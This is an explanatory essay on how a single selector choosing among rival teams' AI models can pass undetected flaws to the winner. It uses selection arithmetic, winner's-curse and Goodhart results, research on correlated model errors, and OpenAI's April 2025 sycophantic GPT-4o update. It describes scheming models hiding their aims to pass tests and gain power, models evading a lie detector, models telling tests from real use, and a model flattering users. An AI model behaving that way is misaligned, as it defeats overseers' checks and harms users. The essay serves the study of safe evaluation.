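# Choosing one model from competing teams: how a single selector can pass on its blind spots

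## What is single-selector down-selection, and why would an AI project use it?

In single-selector down-selection, several teams inside an organisation each build a rival artificial intelligence (AI) model, and one leadership, working from one set of tests, picks the model the organisation will use. The method matters most for a *consolidated project*, a single organisation that does most or all of the frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) in a country or an alliance. No government has publicly set up such a project, but several authors have described one. Its leaders would have ordinary, sensible reasons to choose a model this way.

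An AI project might have four teams, each training a model by its own methods on a share of the project's computers. After a year, the leadership puts all four models through the same tests, which might cover programming, scientific reasoning, resistance to misuse and obedience to instructions. It ranks the models by their total scores, using the same weights for each model. The third team's model comes first, so the project copies it into all its systems: office software for the ministries, laboratory assistants, cyber-defence tools, and the agents that help to train next year's models. The project puts the other three models in storage.

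The process has four steps:

1. Build. Four teams produce four *candidates*, trained models that they offer for deployment.
2. Evaluate. The project applies one *evaluation standard*: the tests, the thresholds and the weight each result carries. Hundreds of people may run the tests, but they all run the same ones.
3. Choose. One leadership picks the winner. The leadership and its evaluation standard together make up the *selector*.
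4. Release. In the simplest version the same leadership gives the go-ahead, and one model goes out in a great many copies.

Four teams build competing models, but the selector makes the only independent judgement about whether the winning model is safe.

### The term in defence procurement

The term "down-selection" comes from defence procurement. A defence ministry pays two or more firms to develop competing designs, often up to working prototypes, then drops all but one before it pays for production. In the US Joint Strike Fighter programme, the Pentagon paid Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build demonstrator aircraft, and in 2001 gave the development contract to Lockheed Martin, whose design became the F-35. The ministry learns about the designs while changes are still cheap, and by choosing a single winner it avoids a second production line and a second stock of spare parts. The result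 depends on the judge as well as the competitors. In January 1975 the US Air Force chose General Dynamics' YF-16 over Northrop's YF-17, but a few months later the Navy, which needed a fighter that could fly from carriers, chose an aircraft developed from the YF-17.

### Proposals for a single project

The best-known official proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, made its first key recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. But the detailed request was for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, plus a defence priority rating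 to move the project's orders up the queue for supplies. Under this plan, the companies could stay separate and nobody would have to choose one model.

A merger would go further. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, weighs this option. One expected benefit is less racing between Western companies, which tempts developers to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson warn that this benefit may be smaller than it looks, partly because teams within a single project could still race each other. They also list benefits of rivalry between companies, which scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. After a merger, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice, and Hadshar and Davidson think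 it would probably be easier to hide a secret loyalty in a model. They are very uncertain, but their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

The remark about racing teams also bears on down-selection, though the paper does not discuss how. Rival teams inside one project would bring back some of the rivalry but not the outsiders. A team leader may spot a flaw in another team's model and have every reason to point it out, but the selector still decides whether the flaw matters.

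Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* comes closer to the four-step picture. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition of democracies, modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that ran early communications satellites. The coalition would have at least a short monopoly on AGI and would contract one or more companies to build it. Major decisions, including which company to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52%, so it could block any of these decisions but not pass one alone. This would limit American power, but it would do less to catch a bad model than the number of voters suggests. If the nine founding governments all base their votes on the same test report, they still amount to one selector.

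In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development. One possible legal route to centralisation is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. Controlling computing hardware might effectively ban large training runs outside the project, though lawyers dispute how far the Act's powers extend. Inside the project, each line of safety research would get its own sub-team, because nobody yet knows which line will work, if any does. The sub-teams would meet regularly and could merge to pursue one line that looked particularly promising.

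This is down-selection of research methods, and a gentle form of it, since people from the abandoned lines would join the favoured one. But somebody has to judge what looks promising, and Hastings-Woodhouse describes the science of evaluating models as still nascent. (The design also includes a board with binding authority over key decisions.)

None of these proposals describes the full contest in the opening, where several finished models are placed in a single ranking and one wins. That contest is an inference that combines the rival teams Hadshar and Davidson mention with the draft treaty's single deciding body. It also assumes that a project with several candidates would want to end up with one.

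### Where things stand in December 2026

Competing companies still develop the frontier models in the United States. Talk of a Manhattan Project for AI has continued since the Commission's report. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes the US energy secretary calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" and argues that nuclear analogies are leading policy astray. Gibbons does find one useful parallel, in the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic already decide on releases that could eventually harm millions of people. In that sense, each company already has a single selector. Consolidation would leave only one selector for everyone, whereas now, if one company misjudges its model, people can still turn to models that other companies judged by their own tests.

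On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump named four officials to lead the US government's newest AI body, the "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The body is much less centralised than its name suggests. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and other groups, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It had no statutory authority or budget at its launch, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

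The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that runs into February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, at its first official meeting, the force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

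The Commerce Department, rather than the force, handles government testing through a voluntary review process. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the department has already used this process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Scott Kupor, one of the force's leaders, told Curi that regulation might be divided among several federal agencies. These accounts describe no power for the force to merge companies, rank their models or stop a release.

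Some critics want the state to go much further and nationalize AI companies, as Ackerman argued at the end of October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Public ownership would create a single selector only if someone also merged the companies' decisions about models, because a government could own several AI companies and let each test and release its own.

### Reasons to choose only one

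Computing power is the most obvious reason. If four teams train at the same time, each gets on average a quarter of the project's chips. Once the leadership thinks it knows which approach is best, it can give that approach all of them. Pooling computing power is also a large part of the case for consolidation. In its note on a Western project, Forethought expects that combining all Western computing power would, taken alone, speed up development. A project that keeps dividing its chips among four teams loses some of that gain.

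Running several models also takes more hardware and staff time than running one. Each model takes up memory on the machines that serve it, and a machine loaded with one model cannot instantly take over work meant for another. Engineers must monitor and update every model and adapt the surrounding software to its behavior, and safety staff must repeat their tests for each one. A project that keeps a single model avoids most of this duplication.

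A project might also choose a single model because one is easier to protect from theft than four. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model. Forethought's proposal for an international project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founding members, with very strong security around the whole project. The losing candidates are also powerful models, though, so the project must either guard their weights or delete them, which reduces the advantage of choosing one.

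Time pressure also favours a single selector. A government that centralises to reach AGI before China will not welcome a second round of tests that takes months. Hadshar and Davidson point out that this motive could make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time. Under that pressure, its leaders will be inclined to choose the top-ranked candidate and move on.

A single choice also makes it clear who is responsible. A named official signs a single decision based on one body of evidence, so investigators know where to start if the model does harm. If four models were running in the same systems, investigators would first have to find out which one failed, and each team could blame interactions with the other models.

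These are good reasons for even a careful project to choose one model, but they don't force it to. The Manhattan Project ran several methods of enriching uranium side by side and built both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, because its leaders could not tell in advance what would work and had the money to pursue more than one option.

### Flaws that the selector cannot see

A *blind spot* is a kind of flaw that the evaluation standard does not detect, or that it rewards. If a model writes sound programs of the length used in the tests but leaves security holes in much longer ones, the standard does not detect the flaw. If the graders prefer answers that agree with them, the standard rewards flattery, because a model that flatters them scores higher than one that corrects their mistakes.

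The most serious blind spots concern a model's aims. A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would not accept. It is *scheming* if it hides those aims to pass tests and gain power later. Scheming is especially difficult for a selector to handle because a scheming model deliberately behaves well in tests.

More evaluators do not necessarily help. If ten inspectors weigh a sack on the same scale, and the scale reads a kilogram light, the average of their readings will also be a kilogram light. This is a *common-mode error*, an error shared by every evaluator or every model in a group, so averaging does not remove it. If each inspector used a different scale with its own small error, the errors would partly cancel. Ten evaluation teams that use the same tests share any errors in those tests, just as the inspectors with one scale share its error.

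After release, the selected model's flaws can cause *correlated failures*, which are failures that occur together because they have the same cause. When every ministry and laboratory runs a copy of the same model, a situation that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too, and a copy used to check another's work may miss the same mistake. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. This would give customers a choice of suppliers, but it would not fully solve the problem, because every product would be based on the same model and the companies could remove an inherited flaw only if their changes happened to affect it.

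### Two forms of the thesis

Competition between teams can protect against a dangerous model even when there is a single selector, so the strong form of the argument against single-selector down-selection, that competition gives no such protection, is wrong. Suppose three of the four candidates readily help a user to design a pathogen, and the standard includes a good test for this. The leadership rejects those three and takes the fourth. A project with only one team might have had only an unacceptable model, and would have been under pressure to release it.

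The weak form is that competition does not protect against flaws the selector cannot see. If the same three candidates in the example instead had a hidden flaw that no test detects, the leadership would have no reason to prefer the fourth. It would rank the models on other qualities and choose the sound one only by luck, with a one-in-four chance if those qualities are unrelated to the flaw. If the selection standard rewards the flaw, the chance is lower, and adding teams can reduce it further.

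The condition about other qualities matters because flaws often occur together. If models with the hidden flaw also tend to do badly on something the leadership does test, the contest will eliminate some of them by accident. A rival team may also find the flaw and persuade the leadership to look for it, so that it is no longer a blind spot. The weak form therefore applies in full only to flaws that don't show up in the scores and that nobody inside the project brings to the leadership's attention. A capable scheming model would try to keep its flaws hidden from both the tests and the people in the project.

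## How does one selector pass its blind spots on to the winner?

A test rejects candidates whose flaws it can detect, so candidates with flaws it can't detect make up a larger share of those that remain. This makes the winner more likely to have such a flaw. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect is and how little adding more teams reduces it.

### A test with a blind spot

The overview *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an example from Matt MacDermott's essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains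 a model, and runs the test once training is over. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea.

Of 100 models made this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so passing multiplies the odds of alignment by nine, from 1 to 9 to even. The result depends heavily on both the share of models that are aligned and how much more likely they are to pass. If only 1% of models were aligned and they were only twice as likely to pass, passing would raise the chance of alignment to about 2%.

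In this example, the test catches every kind of misaligned model equally well. To add a blind spot, suppose 80 of the 90 misaligned candidates have visible flaws, and 10% of those 80 pass. The other 10 have a hidden flaw the test does not detect, so they pass as often as aligned models do.

| Kind of candidate | Number before the test | Pass rate | Number that pass | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
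| Aligned | 10 | 90% | 9 | 34.6% |
| Visible flaw | 80 | 10% | 8 | 30.8% |
| Hidden flaw | 10 | 90% | 9 | 34.6% |
| All | 100 | 26% | 26 | 100% |

A winner taken from the 26 candidates that pass the test has a 34.6% chance of being aligned. Before the test, 10 of the 90 misaligned candidates (11%) have hidden flaws, compared with 9 of the 17 misaligned candidates (53%) that pass it.

The test helped a lot by removing 72 of the 80 candidates with visible flaws. But there were as many candidates with a hidden flaw as aligned ones both before and after the test, and catching more visible flaws cannot change that. Even a test that caught all 80 would leave 9 aligned candidates and 9 with a hidden flaw, so the chance of an aligned winner could not go above 50%. Only another kind of evidence, such as a second test that detects the hidden flaw, could raise it further.

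That improved test would let through 9 misaligned candidates out of 90, as many as MacDermott's, so the two tests have the same error rate. In MacDermott's example the 9 could have any kind of flaw, but here all 9 have the hidden one. Leaders who know only their test's overall error rate can't tell which situation they are in.

The same calculation appears in evolutionary biology as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models that learn by reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the trait itself stays fixed, the equation reads:

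change in the average trait = covariance of relative success and the trait

In the example, a candidate with a hidden flaw is 0.90 / 0.26 = 3.46 times as likely to pass as the average candidate. The covariance is 0.10 × 3.46 − 0.10, or about 0.246, so the share of candidates with a hidden flaw rises from 10% before selection to 34.6% after it. The calculation uses only how often the flaw and passing occur together, so the result is the same whether or not the flaw causes candidates to pass, and whether or not anyone wanted the flaw.

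Soubki and her or his colleagues' experiment makes this concrete.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user about the answer. They rewarded correct answers, not agreement with the hint. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time beats guessing, so following hints tended to earn reward. The experiment trained one model at a time rather than choosing between teams' models, but a trait correlated with success can spread the same way in a contest. If the most capable candidates also tend to share an untested flaw, choosing the winner on capability will spread that flaw.

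### What extra teams change

Suppose four teams each submit one candidate, drawn independently from the population in the table, and the leadership takes the first one that passes. Each candidate has a 26% chance of passing, so the chance that all four fail is 0.74⁴, or about 30%, and the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. The winner still has a 34.6% chance of being aligned, because every candidate that passes comes from the same mix of 9 aligned, 8 visibly flawed and 9 with hidden flaws. With ten teams, the chance that at least one passes would rise to 95%, but the winner's chance of being aligned would still be 34.6%.

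A single team that kept training new models until one passed would also end up at 34.6%, but it would take longer. In this example, extra teams save time and make it less likely that the project has nothing to release.

However, the four draws might not be independent. Perhaps alignment is fairly easy and most ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every team's idea works and a 90% chance that none does. With MacDermott's original test, if one team submits one candidate and it passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If four teams submit candidates and the leadership learns only that at least one passed, the chance is just 24%. The chance falls because, when all four candidates are misaligned, at least one still passes 34% of the time.

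In that world, the losing candidates' test results are evidence about the winner. The winner has a 99.9% chance of being aligned if all four candidates pass, but only a 0.1% chance if one passes and three fail. A leadership that reads only the winner's test report misses this evidence. But even a unanimous pass gives no information about flaws in the selector's blind spot. If the four candidates are as likely as not to share such a flaw, then even after all four pass, the winner is as likely to have it as to be aligned.

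### When the highest score wins

A leadership that ranks candidates, instead of taking the first to pass, tends to pick one whose score is inflated by error. In the simplest model, each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, each accounts for half of the variation in scores and, on average, half of the winner's lead.

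The highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03. Scores vary more than quality alone, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the top score among four candidates averages 1.46 above the mean. Half of that, 0.73, is real quality and the rest is overstatement. With 25 candidates, each half grows to 1.39, so more competition gives the leadership a better model but also makes them overestimate it more.

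Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a general formula for it. The winner's real lead over the average candidate averages *h*² × *S*, where *S* is its measured lead and *h*² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality. The rest of the measured lead is overstatement. If errors had three times the variance of quality, selecting the top scorer of four candidates would bring an average of 0.51 of real quality and 1.54 of overstatement.

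Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small test. When the test used the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Unequal effort can also distort a contest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two equally good systems and reported each one's best score. Taking the best of 3 attempts inflated the score by 1.5 points, and the best of 50 inflated it by 4.0. Across six pairings, the system with more attempts came out ahead 71–88% of the time. A team with spare computing power could therefore win a down-selection just by trying more versions.

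A longer test with fresh questions reduces errors due to luck, but it does not help with a blind spot, because the selector misses the same flaw on the fresh questions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example with no random noise. A decision-maker uses randomised data and a predictive model that is accurate overall, then checks the result on separate data. The model predicts that its top-ranked option will do about as well as the best one possible, but the actual outcome is zero. The model is accurate on ordinary options, but choosing the highest prediction selects an option on which it is wrong.

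### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are still uncommon under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of incomes, but occur far more often. What a high score means therefore depends on which distribution the errors follow.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting for high scores when error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the required score rises, the expected quality of whatever reaches it falls back to the average of the whole field, so the higher scores reflect only error. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make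 it a target.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay by two of the same researchers, explains the intuition. When both parts of the score are normally distributed, each further step up in either part is much rarer than the last, so a very high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of both. When errors are heavy-tailed, it more likely comes from a single enormous error.

In a simplified case, adding candidates first improves the winner's average quality and then lowers it. Suppose one candidate in a hundred fools the test and gains 10 extra points, while the test measures all the others perfectly. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, as before. The winner's quality averages 0.99 with 4 candidates and 1.54 with 25. With 100 it drops to 1.09, because there is now a 63% chance that at least one candidate fools the test, and whenever that happens, one that fools it wins.

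This can matter even with only four teams, because each team may compare hundreds of versions of its own model before it submits one. If it compares them on a copy of the selector's test, all of those versions are in effect entries in the contest.

Whether real errors have heavy tails is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is even weaker. According to a comment published with the earlier essay, if a proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation, the error in a judge's rating would not resemble random noise. This objection applies directly to a scheming model, whose score is wrong because the model is hiding something. Once error and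 quality are linked, according to the essay, strong selection can do worse than picking at random, even with an evaluator that is unbiased on average. The theorems are therefore better read as a warning about how much depends on the shape of the errors than as a forecast for any real contest.

### Teams learn what wins

MacDermott's 50% holds only if nobody trains models to pass the test. The developer in the example uses the test after training, to accept or reject a finished model. MacDermott contrasts this with a developer that penalises the model during training for failing the test. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will tend to make that change without changing the model's aims. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls towards the 10% base rate.

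Inside a consolidated project, the selector's blind spots could pass to the winner without anyone cheating. After the first contest, every team knows which model won and has a good idea why. Teams hire people from the winning group, write practice versions of the tests and keep the training methods that raise practice scores. This can produce a model that does well on the selector's tests but is dangerous in situations they don't cover.

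The damage depends on how many misaligned models retraining gets through the test without changing their aims. In MacDermott's example, 81 of the 90 misaligned models fail. If a third of those pass after retraining with their aims unchanged, 27 more misaligned models join the 18 models that already passed. The chance that a passing model is aligned then drops from 50% (9 in 18) to 20% (9 in 45).

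Training towards a test can also make models better, which is the main argument for doing it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that current alignment methods already rely on imperfect signs of good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a human or an AI judge, and tentatively favours using more of them in training. Whether this helps depends on how far training raises the share of aligned models and how far it weakens the test. Training that made MacDermott's test useless would have to raise the aligned share from 10% to more than 50% to be worthwhile. If aligned models were still three times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, raising the share above 25% would be enough.

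The overview also replies that the line between training on a test and holding it back is not sharp. A final test is less useful the more its failures coincide with those of the tests used in training. Developers might, for example, train against one fixed *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and fit a new probe afterwards for the final check. The new probe could still reveal something, though it would probably share some weaknesses with the old one. Keeping the exact questions secret therefore gives a selector only partial protection, because practising on similar tests also makes the real one less informative.

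An experiment by the research group FAR, described in the overview, suggests that the quality of the test determines which effect is stronger. FAR used a lie detector to help label the models' training data. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. A blind spot is the worst case by this measure, because the selector almost never detects the flaws in it.

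Repeated correction can make matters worse. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which developers catch some of a powerful model's misbehaviour and train against it. Each round leaves the model more careful about misbehaviour they could catch, but no better aligned. *Physics of RL* adds a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward, instead of just learning behaviour that happens to earn it. This is probably because working out what the grader rewards is a single skill that helps on all of a selector's tests, however varied. A toy model is thin evidence, but this one suggests that adding more tests of the same general kind could favour models that work out what the selector rewards.

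### Shared flaws among the rival candidates

If each of four candidates had an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw, all four would have it only once in 10,000 contests. If either all four had the flaw or none did, all four would have it once in 10. Existing models fall between these extremes, and they share many errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers. A contest that eliminates the weaker candidates may therefore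 leave finalists that are more alike than the original field.

Models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about real events to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a higher average correlation, 0.90, in how one group of frontier models deviated across 62 tasks. The figure was still 0.84 after adjusting for some questions being harder for every model.

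These studies measure wrong answers and other visible deviations, not hidden aims, so they cannot show how often rival models would share a hidden misaligned aim. But they make it unsafe to assume that the models' flaws are independent. Teams within one project would probably be more alike than separate companies, since they would share data, software and staff. If the winner had a serious flaw, the stored runner-up might well have it too.

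### The same flaw in every copy

Copies of one model fail together, and Spiro, citing earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, describes their errors as perfectly correlated.

Suppose 100 offices each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing badly when an unusual event occurs. On average, one office fails, whether or not the systems are related. If the systems fail independently, usually a handful fail at most, and the other offices can help. If all 100 offices run the same model on the same input, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that they all fail together, leaving nobody to notice the problem or repair it.

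In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used a single model with the same ranking, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

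### Flaws that build up over generations

A consolidated project would choose a model more than once. Next year's teams may start from this year's winner, learn from its outputs or use it to help with their research, and then face the same evaluation standard.

Suppose we extend the 100-candidate example over several generations, that each generation has the same mix as the candidates that passed the previous round, and that each new model inherits its parent's kind, whether aligned, visibly flawed or flawed in the hidden way. Models with hidden flaws make up 10% of the original field, 34.6% after one round of testing, 47.6% after two and 49.7% after three. The share of aligned models is the same at each stage, and visibly flawed models almost disappear.

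The share of candidates that pass would rise from 26% in the first round to 65% in the second and 86% in the third, but there would still be one model with a hidden flaw for every aligned model. The project's leadership could easily misread the rising pass rate as proof that its teams had learned to build safe models.

If every team builds on a single winner, either all of the next round's candidates inherit the hidden flaw or none do. In this example, the chance that they all inherit it is 34.6%. The teams would then still compete, but over differences unrelated to the flaw.

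Eicher (2026) explored a more elaborate version in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had an effect on test results and a real value to the world. Models that did well on the test left more descendants. In one set of runs, 10% of the beliefs came from a deceptive group that scored well but did harm. By the end, about 32% of the beliefs in the population were deceptive. Selection may not account for the whole increase, because Eicher counts any belief that scores well and does harm as deceptive, and some beliefs from the other groups probably met that definition from the start.

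Eicher also tried several remedies. Changing the test over time did not help on its own and lowered the models' real value. Making evaluators better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which a project under pressure might not accept. Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and random new beliefs reduced deception and kept test scores up. The simulation is very abstract, so its percentages are weak evidence about real models. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that changing the test would be enough.

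*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that modify themselves and keep the versions with the best scores. Selection favours versions that are good at appearing safe, so the gap between behaviour in evaluation and behaviour in use widens over the generations. Evaluation is harder than deception because tests must hold up for every input, while deception has to work only on inputs like those in the tests.

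An overrated winner may also be hard to replace. Hu and Tang point out that when a project reuses a test, each challenger must beat the current model's score, including any boost from luck. They call this possible effect *lock-in*. Their results are consistent with it, though they did not isolate it as the cause. A hidden flaw that raises scores could protect a winner in the same way, and its effect, unlike that of luck, would persist on a new test of the same kind.

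### What the competition is worth

The value of competition is clearest when a project is under pressure to release something even if every candidate fails. With one team and the original population of 100, the released model is aligned 10% of the time, has a hidden flaw 10% and a visible flaw 80%. If there are four independent teams and the leadership takes the first candidate that passes, or a random one if none does, the chance of a visible flaw falls to 51% and the chance of an aligned model rises to 25%.

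That refutes the strong thesis that competition under one selector gives no protection. But the chance of releasing a model with a hidden flaw also rises from 10% to 25%, as the weak thesis predicts. Adding more teams makes the project less likely to release a model with a flaw its test can detect, but an aligned model and one with a hidden flaw remain equally likely to be released.

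## Has this happened with released AI models?

No public account describes rival teams competing under one selector and the winner turning out to have a flaw that the selector could not detect, but parts of this process have happened publicly. In April 2025 OpenAI picked one version of a model out of many and released it to all ChatGPT users, then withdrew it within days because of a flaw that none of its release tests measured. Meta tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Several companies' models can now often distinguish tests from real use, which could mislead a selector about every candidate at once.

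### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, reached all users and made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed the company's review.

The update had outperformed other versions of the same model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then tried those on some users. The most successful version was called HH internally. All the versions came from one company, so the case can't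 show whether independent teams would have produced a better candidate.

OpenAI began its review with *offline evaluations*, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, here covering mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet added their work to that process.

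The company also relied on spot checks, informally called "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, but the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had opened a channel on Slack, an office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, staff had already identified the flaw, and only the formal tests missed it.

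A model that flattered well-meaning users could pass all of OpenAI's safety evaluations. The evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm. OpenAI also tested the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

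The last part of the review was A/B testing, in which a company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team did its check at this point, when leadership already had good results from users.

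The A/B tests had the same flaw as the training. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users often approve of agreeable answers, so training on their approval probably made the model more flattering, and testing for approval then made the flattery look like an improvement. Testing more versions would probably have made choosing a flattering one even more likely.

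The update had scored well and users liked it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back solely because a few expert testers were uneasy. It released the update, but later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been "picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". OpenAI could have tested for the flaw, which was sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

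Users complained right away. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The speed of this correction is limited evidence about more dangerous flaws, because GPT-4o flattered people openly, whereas a scheming model would try to hide its aims from users as well as testers.

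Going back to the previous version, GG, from late March, did not remove the flaw either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it had presumably passed much the same review as HH, and that review did not measure sycophancy.

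OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so one mistaken choice of model could affect a huge number of conversations. The harm is hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so these cases are probably better evidence about the versions before and after it, and they do not show how much of the harm came from flattery.

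### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release. It would block a release based on testers' impressions even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised better offline tests, an early trial for volunteers in some cases, and an explanation of known limitations with each update.

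OpenAI soon published results from the sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model it released that August, gives sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

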